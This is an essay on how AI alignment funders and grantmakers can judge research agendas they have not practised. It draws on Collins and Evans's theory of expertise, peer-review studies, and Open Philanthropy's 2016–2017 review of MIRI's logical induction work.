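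Sociological discrimination means judging a technical dispute by how people conduct it. The standard example is from 1999, when South African President Thabo Mbeki defended his government's refusal to give pregnant women AZT, a drug that makes them less likely to pass HIV to their babies, by pointing to a large scientific literature on its dangers. Martin Weinel, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, argued that there was no longer a genuine scientific controversy. A database search found only one peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s that concluded the risks outweighed the benefits, and hundreds that concluded the opposite. That one paper had appeared in a little-cited journal and relied mainly on studies from the 1980s and early 1990s. Safety reviews of the drug written in 2000 left it out. Someone with no training in pharmacology could have found all this out.

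The same signs could easily mislead a funder about a dormant agenda. An agenda that lost its researchers for lack of money will also have few recent papers and old references, and reviewers will tend to leave it out. Weinel was considering a decision that somebody had to make at once, so siding with a large majority was sensible. But a funder who wants insurance in case the majority is wrong needs to know why researchers stopped working on the agenda.

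Counting citations won't answer this question. Collins and colleagues think that citation counts can help identify established papers but are poor at picking out what will matter next, and that some fields, such as sheep farming, have no citations to count. Alignment researchers write papers, but they also publish a lot of their work as forum posts.

### Expertise that has gone out of date

A person can also stop being a contributory expert. Collins and Evans give the example of Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, whose views contributed to Mbeki's decision. They call both men Nobel laureates, but only Mullis was one. He won the chemistry prize in 1993, according to The New York Review of Books, which quotes his foreword to Duesberg's book *Inventing the AIDS Virus*. Duesberg was a Berkeley professor and a pioneer of research on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Philpott's letter defending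 Duesberg, *HIV Questioned*, summarises his conclusion that HIV is harmless and that drugs and other non-infectious factors cause AIDS. Duesberg was wrong, and his earlier achievements made his error more persuasive.

Duesberg fits the category better than Mullis. He had done important work on closely related viruses before he fell behind the research on HIV. Mullis won his prize for a method of copying DNA, so his knowledge of AIDS was never very deep. His case looks more like referred expertise without the interactional expertise that is supposed to go with it.

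In alignment, a researcher who leaves to work for a funder could fall behind within a couple of years, because the models and methods change quickly. Expertise in a dormant agenda should stay current for longer, because although the former practitioner may forget things, there will be few new results to miss.

The table below adds downward discrimination, which requires only enough knowledge to recognise someone who knows even less. Collins and colleagues mention a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them. The alignment examples are invented.

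| Category | What it permits | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Technical referred expertise | Using skill from one field in another, after learning to talk with the people there | A former interpretability researcher spots a flaw in the design of a debate experiment |
| Referred discrimination | Judging specialists by experience of specialists elsewhere | A grantmaker who used to fund biology doubts that a theory will be ready for engineers in a year |
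| Domain-specific discrimination | Weighing a result by what insiders know about the person behind it | A theorist takes an unfinished proof seriously because its author's sketches usually hold up |
| Sociological discrimination | Judging the state of a dispute by how people conduct it | A strategist notices that critics stopped discussing an agenda without ever answering it |
| Downward discrimination | Rejecting claims from people who know less | A grantmaker turns down a plan to make models honest by instructing them not to lie |
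| Outdated contributory expertise | Explaining how the work went up to a certain date | A former researcher recognises an old problem in a new proposal but doesn't know about a recent solution |

### How grantmakers describe their work

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team includes both former researchers and people from other fields. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, has advertised places for junior grantmakers on the team. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists four staff who would be mentors. Both programme officers used to do research. Mendel was a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Max Nadeau worked on interpretability and on robustness (how well models cope with unusual or hostile inputs). The chief of staff came from operations and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the operations associate came from management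 consulting.

In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel explains that the organisation has many generalist grantmakers and few technical specialists. On large grants he often works with a generalist, who checks, for example, whether the applicant has a healthy board of directors. This gives him more time to consider which agendas are promising. The generalist's work is closer to ordinary management than to alignment research, and a generalist can do it well without following the science.

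Mendel spends his technical time talking to leading researchers, reading papers and going to conferences, and has less time for low-level details. He doesn't expect to publish papers in the foreseeable future. Someone with this routine will build up interactional expertise across a wide area, but their contributory expertise will probably start to go out of date.

Grantmakers on less technical teams seem to rely on other people even more. A former governance grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote in 2026 that someone in the job might know one or two areas well, but has a broad remit and must defer "a decent amount". Grantmakers then have to explain promising grants to senior colleagues, who approve them with less time and context. A grant can therefore depend on a researcher's judgement, a grantmaker's understanding of it and a senior colleague's trust in the grantmaker.

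In May 2026 a manager at the organisation wrote that generalist grantmaking roles often suit people straight out of university, though some specialist and senior roles require several years of experience. MATS describes a technical background as slightly less important for generalists. New graduates can learn to check budgets and interview referees, but they can hardly have much referred discrimination, which comes from years of dealing with specialists and seeing which of their promises came true.

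Even experienced staff may have less expertise than one would expect. In 2025 the head of an AI policy group reviewed the career histories of staff at five large AI safety funders. He found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism, the philanthropic movement with which these funders are associated. He also argued that grantmakers in AI governance learn slowly from experience because it is hard to tell afterwards which grants worked. He was not a neutral observer, since he had dealt with these funders as a grantee and was unhappy with how they made decisions. Still, his point about slow learning applies to much of alignment theory, where a funder might wait many years to find out whether a grant was a mistake.

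### What difference does technical knowledge make?

Nadeau commented on Mendel's post that he thought the team would have made fewer grants in interpretability and theory without Mendel. He also thought those grants would have had less impact, because he knew these areas much less well than Mendel did.

Most of the difference Nadeau described came before there were proposals to judge. Mendel helped write the sections on interpretability and theory in the 2025 call for proposals, and Nadeau believed the applications were better than if he had written those sections himself. Mendel could also suggest improvements to applicants and think of projects that Nadeau would not have. Mendel evaluated proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them to colleagues, so the team could make more grants, in more varied areas. Nadeau listed better discernment between proposals last, as the obvious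 benefit.

Nadeau had done interpretability research too, so the comparison is between two former researchers. A grantmaker who had never done research in either area would presumably have missed even more. But the comparison rests on one person's estimate of what would have happened without a colleague, given in a discussion meant to attract applicants, and nobody has checked it against the grants.

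Another commenter published criticism of Coefficient Giving and then had three calls with its staff. The commenter concluded that the organisation could fund work on what the commenter saw as the hard parts of alignment, but mostly didn't, because most of its grantmakers lacked technical models of those problems. The commenter thought some of them, including Mendel, understood a fair amount. The commenter guessed that a single grantmaker who understood the problems deeply might roughly double the amount of really well-directed money, and perhaps improve the organisation in other ways.

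The commenter also had a plausible explanation for the gap. Most people who talk to grantmakers want money for something specific, so these conversations are a poor way to pass on general knowledge. The physicists had no such reason to impress Collins. Many of the people who have the models grantmakers lack are also bad at describing the mainstream experimental approach in terms its supporters would accept. Grantmakers who hear their own side misdescribed may give too little weight to the rest of what they hear.

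The grantmakers may understand these arguments and disagree with them. People who believe a problem is central tend to think that anyone who neglects it hasn't understood it, so we can't tell from the commenter's testimony whether the grantmakers are ignorant of the arguments or unconvinced by them. Mendel's own admission is stronger evidence. He wrote that when his team isn't doing something a reader would like it to do, there is a good chance the team lacks either the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. He was recruiting, so he had some reason to emphasise the shortage, but few organisations would invent a weakness like this.

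The two commenters disagree about how well the team is doing, but both expect a grantmaker's knowledge to affect which areas get funded at all. A dormant agenda may have no applications to compare, so that knowledge probably matters more there than skill at ranking proposals.

### The technical and political phases of a decision

Policy staff have to work out which parts of a decision require expertise. Collins and colleagues divide public decisions about technology into a technical phase, which is about what is true, and a political phase, which is about preferences and priorities. People have a place in the technical phase if they have relevant expertise or experience, and in the political phase if the outcome affects them. Citizens can ask a representative to act for them in the political phase, but an expert can send a substitute to the technical phase only if that person is equally expert.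 The phases aren't consecutive, and a discussion may move back and forth between them.

Collins and colleagues think the political phase should always take priority in a democracy. Ministers may reject expert advice, but they must not misrepresent what the experts think or how much they agree. Mbeki could have refused on political grounds to distribute the drugs and taken responsibility, but instead he told the public that the science was unsettled.

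A decision starts with political framing, which sets the question and its priority, and technical formulation, which settles which kinds of expertise the question requires. Collins and colleagues want technical experts to do the technical formulation. The scientists who came to Cumbria after Chernobyl asked, roughly, how long radioactive isotopes last and how they behave in soil and vegetation. The farmers had nothing to contribute to the problem formulated this way. If the scientists had asked about the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures, they would have seen that they needed the farmers.

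This example also shows that experts can get the formulation wrong, as politicians have in other cases. Collins and colleagues would give the job to practitioners from the field and a few social scientists who understand how science works. They call this group "The Owls" because owls can turn their heads to look in opposite directions.

People sometimes present a political aim as a technical one. When Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation, environmental campaigners forced it to dispose of the structure on land. Everyone in the technical debate eventually agreed that sinking it would have done less ecological damage. Some opponents may have wanted to keep the sea pure, which Collins and colleagues consider a legitimate aim as long as nobody presents it as a finding about pollution. Similarly, a funder might turn down an alignment agenda because it could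 help companies build more powerful models. That is a respectable reason, but researchers will draw the wrong conclusion if the funder tells them the work was technically weak.

Collins and colleagues put funders and philanthropists in the political phase, because they can change the direction of research by paying for it. This fits a donor who decides to care about AI risk, but is a weaker fit for the grantmakers who spend the donor's money, because choosing between two proof strategies is a technical judgement no matter who pays for the work.

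### Drafting a funding call

Suppose a government sets aside £20 million for alignment research and asks its policy staff to write the call for proposals. Ministers first decide that the money should reduce the risk of losing control of very capable AI systems rather than, say, the risk of AI-assisted fraud. This is political framing. Alignment researchers can tell ministers how likely they think each danger is, but have no special authority over how much the public should pay to avoid it.

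The staff then have to say what kind of research they want. If they ask for better ways to train and test today's language models, they will hear mainly from people who run experiments on those models. Logicians and other mathematicians may also apply if the staff ask how anyone could trust an AI system that is more capable than its overseers and able to rewrite itself. Both requests are consistent with the ministers' decision and differ only in how they formulate the technical problem, so a junior official could unknowingly rule out agent foundations with one sentence.

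The usual way of drafting a call for proposals offers only limited protection against leaving out a dormant research agenda. According to MATS, writing a section at Coefficient Giving usually involves a long literature review and gathering views from many outside people. The review can turn up a dormant agenda, but the people consulted might lead the drafter to drop it, since most of them will be working on something else. To avoid this, the drafter would have to find a former practitioner, and would first have to know that there was a reason to look for one.

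Reviewers assess the proposals in the technical phase. Suppose they agree that one proposal, to revive a theoretical agenda, is competent but has perhaps a 5 per cent chance of producing anything useful. Ministers could reasonably fund it anyway. Collins and Evans imagine a case in which strong gravitational waves, which physicists have good reason to think do not exist, would cause cancer in people living near power lines. The higher stakes should not make physicists more inclined to believe in the waves, but officials might still pay for more research into a possibility that the physicists would otherwise ignore.

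A funder can therefore support an unlikely agenda as insurance without proving its reviewers wrong, as long as it reports their estimate honestly. It still depends on them for that estimate, because a 5 per cent chance might be worth funding where a 0.01 per cent chance would not be, and the political phase offers no way to tell the two apart. Ministers also cannot always wait for researchers to agree, since, as Collins and Evans observed in 2002, political decisions have to be made faster than scientific consensus forms.

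### Twenty agendas or one

A generalist strategist who follows twenty agendas and works 220 days a year can give each one an average of at most 11 days a year. Over ten years, that adds up to at most 110 days per agenda, or half a working year. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) describes ten especially intense years in a single field, and even he fell behind once he went to fewer meetings.

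The comparison is a little unfair, because the languages of the twenty agendas overlap. Collins thinks of expertises as nested. The people who design mirror suspensions belong to the larger group who build detectors, who belong to the gravitational-wave community, which is part of physics. Someone fluent in the language of a larger group has a head start in learning the language of each smaller group within it. Agendas that experiment on language models share much of their vocabulary, as do several of the mathematical ones. If the strategist's twenty agendas fall into four such families, she has 55 days a year for each family, compared with 11 for each agenda.

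Collins points out that each gravitational-wave physicist learns only one or two narrow practical skills and relies on conversation to follow everyone else's work. An outsider who talks to them all is therefore not much worse off than a newcomer who has learned one of the skills. This makes a strategist's position seem less hopeless, at least within a family of agendas whose researchers talk to each other regularly.

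It is harder to be optimistic about interactional expertise across families of research agendas. A review of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist objected that Collins and Evans's scheme works when one specialty is clearly relevant to a problem, but less well when many specialties and mediators compete. Alignment is much more like the second case. Researchers in agent foundations and interpretability disagree about what the problem is, so a strategist can't learn a neutral language for comparing them. Physics has a milder version of this difficulty. Reyes Galindo (2014) studied how theoretical and experimental physicists use each other's knowledge, and explained the social distance between them partly in terms of trust. A strategist who can't follow an argument in an unfamiliar agenda will also have to decide whom to trust.

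Immersion in one agenda has its own drawbacks. Someone who has spent ten years with interpretability researchers knows which of their results to believe, but has probably also absorbed their opinion of agent foundations. A strategist who spends 11 days a year with each group is less likely to take on any one group's prejudices, and can notice that an agenda is losing people or that two groups are unknowingly working on the same problem. But she is unlikely to notice that a group's members have privately stopped believing one of their central results unless one of them tells her.

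## Can someone who has never practised an agenda judge it?

A funder who has never done agent foundations research may still have to decide whether a proposal in it is any good. An optimist could argue that this is no great obstacle:

1. People who spend long enough among a field's researchers can match their technical judgement in conversation without doing the research.
2. Funders judge research agendas by talking and reading, as peer reviewers do.
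3. Funders can spend long enough among the researchers.

If all of this is true, funders can judge agendas they have never practised, but judging covers several questions. A funder may want to know whether the work is competent, whether the problem matters, or whether this particular team will make progress. The answers can differ, because a team can do competent work on an unimportant problem or make no progress on an important one.

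### How far Collins got with Barish

Collins's argument with Barish in 2000 is a good test of whether someone who can discuss a field fluently can also make technical judgements about it, because a transcript survives and later measurements showed what happened to the detectors.

LIGO splits a laser beam and sends the halves down two perpendicular arms, where mirrors send the light back. A passing gravitational wave makes one arm slightly longer and the other slightly shorter, in proportion to their length. A wave that alters lengths by one part in 10²¹ would change a 40-metre arm by 4 × 10⁻²⁰ metres and a four-kilometre arm by 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. Barish put the noise in the 40-metre prototype at about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. That noise would hide the wave in the prototype but would be about 40 times smaller than the signal in the four-kilometre detector,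 so Barish expected the extra length to provide the remaining sensitivity. He allowed that some unknown source might double the noise, but not multiply it by 20.

In his commentary on the transcript, which Collins and Evans reprint, Collins admits that this looked like a "killer" point. He stops there and invites readers to work out what he should say next. He tells them that anyone who can't do this has less interactional expertise than he does, even if his clear explanation of the physics has made them feel they understand it. This warning probably applies to grantmakers too, since a well-written proposal can make them feel they understand the research.

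Collins responded by asking why the big detectors needed power recycling if the extra length was enough. They need it because light arrives as separate photons, and random variation in how many arrive can look like a signal. With more light, this "shot noise" becomes relatively smaller. Power recycling increases the light by using a mirror in front of the laser to send back light that would otherwise leave the detector.

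The big detectors would therefore differ from the prototype in design as well as length, so Barish had to concede that new noise was possible. Collins added that Robbie Vogt, an earlier director of LIGO, had claimed that unexpected noise appeared whenever the design changed. Barish classed that noise, too, as a technical problem rather than a fundamental limit.

By then Collins had shown that Barish's scaling argument was incomplete. To show that the gap mattered, he would have needed at least a rough estimate of how much power recycling would add to the noise and how hard that noise would be to remove. The published exchange contains no such estimate from him.

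Both men were partly right. The new design did add noise, and some of it remained unexplained, but LIGO still worked. The detectors ran at their design sensitivity between November 2005 and autumn 2007. *All-sky LIGO Search for Periodic Gravitational Waves in the Early S5 Data* (2008) puts their noise at the most sensitive frequencies very near the goal of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres per root hertz. According to *LIGO* (2007), a description of the instruments, the systems that controlled the recycling mirror added noise, much of which the team had to cancel electronically. Between 50 and 100 hertz, the known sources usually did not explain all the noise the team measured, though in one detector they came within a factor of two of it over roughly that range.

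There were practitioners on both sides of this argument, so it was not a case of a practitioner defeating an outsider. Collins had taken his objection from Bob Spero, a scientist on the project, which Vogt had run. Collins was useful because he had listened to both sides and could identify where they disagreed. He did worse when he worked alone. Years later he tried to use his knowledge of the physics to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, disagreed with the physicists and ended up in another heated argument. Collins and Evans describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

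Collins concluded that interactional expertise is almost never enough for a decision like Barish's, and that such decisions should stay with the core group of scientists. His reason was that Barish had to act on his judgement and Collins did not. That doesn't rule out grantmakers, who also have to act on theirs. But the exchange suggests a second reason, which does apply to them. After both men agreed that the argument had a gap, somebody had to decide how serious it was, and being able to discuss the physics was not enough to decide that.

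Someone with interactional expertise can therefore find a weak point in a research plan, but may have to ask practitioners how much it matters. Collins could ask them because Barish was willing to argue with him and Spero had already objected. A funder looking at a dormant agenda may find only its last supporter, with nobody left who knows the work well enough to object.

### Research ideas before and after execution

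Peer reviewers mostly work with documents and discussion. Collins and colleagues call interactional expertise the medium of communication in peer review, and Collins and Evans think reviewers could not assess grant applications without it. This seems right as a description of how funders decide. However, a proposal may not contain the information needed to tell whether the research will work.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this with ideas for new ways to prompt language models. In an earlier study, 49 researchers and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had produced ideas, and 79 experts had scored ideas from both. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas. They chose topics they knew, but the organisers assigned the ideas at random without revealing whether a person or the AI had written them. The researchers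 had three months, spent an average of 103 hours each, and submitted their code and a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the main method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

The table gives average scores out of ten. The correlations compare each idea's score before execution with its score afterwards. A correlation of 1 would mean that the later scores rose in a straight line with the earlier ones, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

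| | Human ideas: before | After | Correlation | AI ideas: before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | −0.08 | 5.8 | 4.7 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.21 | 5.7 | 3.9 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but their scores fell much more afterwards. The human ideas kept roughly the same averages for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. Even so, the reviewers seem to have judged individual human ideas poorly, because the correlations show that scores given before execution barely predicted how those ideas would compare with each other afterwards.

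Some reviewers had known they were guessing. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. After execution, reviewers paid more attention to the results, the choice of comparisons and the cost of computing. Some problems appeared only when researchers tried to carry out the ideas. One AI-generated idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Six others called for people to evaluate the model's answers, but the researchers used cheaper automatic checks instead. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

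The study is too small to show that reviewers cannot predict anything. With 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, a correlation had to reach about 0.46 or 0.40 respectively to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest but useful ability. All the ideas concerned prompting. A good reader may learn more from a proposal in mathematical theory, where a sketch of the proof is already part of the work, though a sketch can look convincing until someone tries to fill it in.

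More importantly, the people who scored the ideas in advance were practitioners, so their poor forecasts cannot be evidence that practitioners judge proposals better than outsiders do. If anything, the results suggest a smaller gap, because a funder without contributory expertise is at less of a disadvantage if contributory experts can't tell much from a proposal either.

The study also suggests that a funder who is unsure about a proposal could pay for a three-month trial and then judge the result, at least where that is long enough to produce one. Researchers in the study received $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, so each test cost about $2,700 on average, plus computing. Experienced alignment researchers would cost far more, but even at 20 times the price, a trial would cost $54,000. For a theory that might take ten years, a short trial would mostly show whether the researchers work well together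 and can state their problem clearly.

### Do reviewers judge better in their own field?

If doing the research improves judgement, reviewers should be better at judging proposals close to their own work. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) examined almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of active scientists score applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

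She also needed to measure the quality of applications, including those the NIH rejected. Applicants for these grants often do so much of the research in advance that they publish it whether or not they get the money. Li matched the titles of applications to papers by the same scientists, counting only papers published too soon for the grant to have affected them, and measured quality by citations to those papers.

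Scientists whom reviewers cite may simply be better scientists, so just comparing them with other applicants would have been misleading. Li used the fact that each committee has permanent members, who serve for four years and have more influence, and temporary members with similar qualifications. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers, but with different numbers of permanent members among them. Each additional close permanent reviewer raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

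This was favouritism, but the close reviewers also knew more. The correlation Li used to measure how well committees recognised good research was over 50 per cent higher for applicants who worked in the same area as at least one permanent member. She estimated that treating these applicants as if they had no such connection would lower the quality of the research the NIH supports by 2 to 3 per cent. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

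For alignment funders, the result is encouraging but limited. All the reviewers were practising biomedical scientists, so Li compared scientists near a topic with scientists further from it, rather than practitioners with people who could only talk about the science. Her measure of closeness may not even separate those two groups, because a scientist can follow and cite work without being able to do it. Citations are also a poor measure of quality for a dormant agenda, because hardly anyone is left to cite it.

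*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports a different bias. The researchers ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators. Across 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones.

The two studies measured closeness differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. A scientist who has cited an applicant probably sees some value in the applicant's work, while one who only works on the same topic may notice more faults or see a rival. The NIH's permanent reviewers also influence where their own field's money goes. Whatever the explanation, a funder can't correct for insiders' bias by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the bias may help applicants in one setting and hurt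 them in another.

Reviewers' tendency to penalize novel proposals is a particular problem for dormant agendas. An attempt to revive an agenda may look highly novel to reviewers who entered the field after work on it had stopped, even if the ideas are 15 years old. They may mark it down for being unfamiliar, with nobody on the panel to explain it.

Reviewers also seem better at rough sorting than fine ranking. According to Lab Manager, Arturo Casadevall and his colleagues found that the NIH's scores could separate the top 20 per cent of proposals from those in the bottom half. Within the top 20 per cent, the scores hardly predicted which projects would be cited most. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) mentions that some critics of peer review have therefore suggested rejecting the clearly deficient proposals and choosing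 among the rest by lottery. Funders would then need only enough expertise for the rough sorting, but a lottery can't help a dormant agenda if nobody submits proposals for it.

### Choosing whom to trust

Funders could probably get enough immersion in one active agenda by paying someone to spend years among its researchers. They can't do this for all 70 agendas, and a strategist who follows 20 has at most 11 days a year for each. Immersion in a dormant agenda is harder still because there is no longer a community to join. A grantmaker can interview its former researchers but can't hear them argue with each other about new results.

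Most funders therefore rely on advisers, but a funder who cannot tell good work from bad may also be unable to tell good advisers from bad ones. Asking a second set of advisers to choose the first leaves the funder with the same problem of choosing the second set. *Networking and Expert Consulting As Rationality Bottlenecks*, a forum post, gives an everyday version of this problem, in which a patient's reason for getting a second doctor's opinion could also justify getting a third or a fourth.

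The alignment researcher John Wentworth applied this worry to money in *What Money Cannot Buy*, which he posted in February 2020 on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. A related post, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, uses Jeff Bezos as an example. Even if someone could turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer in five years, Bezos could not distinguish that person from the thousands of others who claim to know how, many of whom sincerely believe it.

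Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a harsher claim about alignment in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that funders can't simply pay brilliant people from other fields to solve the problem, because those people won't know where the real difficulties are and won't be able to tell good work from bad. He thinks the funders won't be able to tell either, unless he evaluates everything for them, which he says he doesn't have the stamina to do. Even if the claim is true, it is hard for a funder to use, because a funder who can't judge alignment work would also have trouble judging whether Yudkowsky is the right person to judge it.

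*Scientists Know Better Than You*, a Scientific American interview about scientific authority, offers the more hopeful view that outsiders can work out who has the right expertise and experience to contribute. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman had already considered how a layperson might choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments and how well they answer each other, how many other experts agree with each of them, what independent assessors think of them, whether they have interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

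Some of these are weak in a field as small as alignment. Goldman points out that extra supporters add little if they all simply believe one leader. Ten researchers who learned an agenda from the same person may be closer to one independent opinion than to ten. Almost everyone qualified to advise on an agenda will also have worked on it, competed with it or left it, so a funder looking for a disinterested adviser may end up with someone who doesn't know the subject.

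Track records are more promising because they can end the regress. In Goldman's example, a layperson who can't follow the astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse takes place. Nobody can yet check an adviser's opinion about aligning superintelligent systems in this way. But an adviser can predict whether a monitor will catch deception in a new model, whether a team will finish a proof within a year, or whether other researchers will find an error in it. Funders could ask advisers to write down such predictions before each grant, and then check the predictions themselves afterwards.

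Judging an adviser by their predictions requires many predictions. An adviser who gets 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions right would need to answer about 50 before their record was likely to look clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Interpretability could supply that many questions in a year or two, but they would be hard to find in agent foundations, and a dormant agenda would supply none. Success in one area is also imperfect evidence of skill in another. Someone who predicts next year's experiments well may be no better than anyone else at predicting which theory will matter in 20 years.

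A funder can also have advisers argue with each other, hoping, as in AI debate, that the exchange will help a less expert judge decide who is right. An outsider reading the exchange between Collins and Barish can see that power recycling was a gap in Barish's first argument, but could not have known in 2000 whether the noise would be manageable. Debate can also mislead a funder because some advisers are better at arguing than at judging research.

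Discussion can also push scores down. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and then saw other evaluators' scores. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones. Whether the other evaluators came from similar fields had no measurable effect. A funder who wants to guard against a mistaken consensus should therefore record each adviser's opinion before the discussion, so that one confident critic doesn't turn the group against an unusual proposal before anyone has defended it.

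Yudkowsky doubted that people could check alignment research done by AI systems. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in almost every area of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. If so, funders only need advisers who can recognise that an idea works, and there should be more of them than people who could have invented it.

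However, Christiano's point applies best to finished work. Si and colleagues' reviewers had a much harder task before execution, when they had only a plan to check. Christiano's point also depends on the people checking agreeing on what counts as a solution. Yudkowsky and Christiano both know the field very well but still disagree about how difficult the problem is and which research would help.

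A funder with a lot of money can partly avoid choosing between agendas. Giving $1 million to each of the 70 or so agendas would cost about $70 million, or about 4 per cent of what the largest AI safety funders together expect to give in 2026. Wentworth's argument is strongest when thousands of people claim to have the answer and the funder can back only one, and weaker when there are few enough serious candidates to list. But somebody still has to decide which agendas to list, and the list would grow quickly once people learned that every agenda on it received $1 million.

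### Competence, importance and progress

The NIH already asks its reviewers for something like the three judgements. The first reviewers of an application score it on five criteria: whether the problem is important, whether the ideas are new, whether the approach is sound, whether the applicant is qualified, and whether the applicant's institution can support the work. The whole committee then discusses the stronger applications and gives each a single overall score. The NIH funds applications almost entirely in order of that score until the money runs out.

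A single score hides differences that matter to an alignment funder. Suppose reviewers give one proposal nine out of ten for competence, four for the importance of the problem and eight for the team's chance of progress. They give another seven, ten and four on the same criteria, so both average seven. The first is a safe way to produce papers, while the second might be worth funding as insurance.

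Competence is the easiest of the three to judge from outside, because the funder can consult experts from other fields. A logician who has never worked on alignment can check a proof in agent foundations, and a statistician can check the analysis of a debate experiment. Mistakes of this kind are often visible in the work itself. But the logician may confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions without noticing that no real AI system could satisfy them.

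Practitioners have less of an advantage in judging whether a problem matters. They chose their field because they thought it mattered, and have often spent years on it since. Li quotes an NIH reviewer describing how a neurotoxicologist sees it: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." A generalist strategist who compares many agendas is less likely to think this way. However, the importance of an alignment problem usually depends on technical claims. The problem of AI systems that rewrite themselves is urgent only if developers will build such systems and a mathematical theory could help them in time. A strategist can identify these assumptions and ask people from rival agendas about each one, much as Collins took Spero's objection to Barish.

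It is hardest to judge whether a team will make progress, and practising the agenda may help less than one would expect. Si and colleagues' reviewers knew the field but could not reliably predict which ideas would work. A grantmaker who has watched many teams in other fields succeed and fail may judge this as well as a practitioner, by noticing that the members disagree about the plan or that nobody has time to lead it. It also helps to ask what the team should have to show after six months and what result would persuade its members to stop. Practitioners are still better at judging whether slow progress is normal for the problem. In agent foundations, a year without a theorem might mean that the team is stuck, or that it spent the year discovering that its definitions were wrong.

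The three judgements also call for different advisers. A funder might ask a mathematician from outside alignment about the proofs, a critic from another agenda about the importance of the problem, and a former colleague of the applicants about the team. The funder can check the mathematician's answer more easily than the critic's. When combining the answers, the funder should not treat the mathematician's confidence in the proofs as evidence that the problem matters.

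## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research, 2016–2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, whose main work at the time was agent foundations. It found the research especially hard to evaluate because MIRI worked outside academia, its problems often fell between the usual subfields of computer science, and few people clearly had the background to assess them. Open Philanthropy therefore organised an unusually thorough review and explained the resulting grant at length. MIRI published its own forecasts of what the reviewers would think, so outsiders can compare what each side expected with what happened. Hardly any of the reviewers saw the most important result in the dispute.

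### Logical induction

Mathematics determines the digit of π that lies 10¹⁰⁰ places after the decimal point, but nobody has computed it. Someone betting on it would sensibly give each of the ten digits a 10 per cent chance. The usual way of applying probability theory to logic doesn't allow this, because anything that follows from the axioms must have a probability of 1 and anything that contradicts them a probability of 0, even if working out which is which would take longer than the age of the universe.

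MIRI's *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language and revises those probabilities as it runs longer. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea as a stock market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share and has to buy or sell at that price, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly settles some of the statements by working through proofs.

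Suppose the reasoner charges 30 cents for each of a long series of claims that some distant digit of π is a 7. A trader can sell a share in every claim and owe $1 for each one that turns out to be true. About one claim in ten does, so the trader takes in 30 cents a share, pays out 10 cents on average and keeps 20. To stop losing money, the reasoner has to move its price towards 10 cents. Similarly, if the reasoner prices a statement at 60 cents and the opposite statement at 50 cents, a trader who sells both receives $1.10 and owes $1, because exactly one of the two must be true.

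The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. The definition covers only traders whose strategies can be computed in polynomial time, which roughly means that the computing time doesn't grow too quickly as the days go by. The researchers proved from this condition that a logical inductor learns patterns among mathematical truths, often long before it could check them one by one. It also learns sensible odds for statements that look random, and accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. These guarantees concern the long run, and the algorithm is much too slow for practical use.

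MIRI cared about this because an AI system deciding whether to trust a rewritten version of itself would have to predict what a long computation will do without running it. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, thought any general AI would face this kind of uncertainty, and that developers would find it easier to understand how a system reasons if they had a theory of reasoning with limited time. He didn't expect anyone to build advanced AI out of formal logic. Soares (2018) later called logical induction an interesting hint about how probability works in mathematics, though not a full answer, in *2018 Update*.

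### How the review worked

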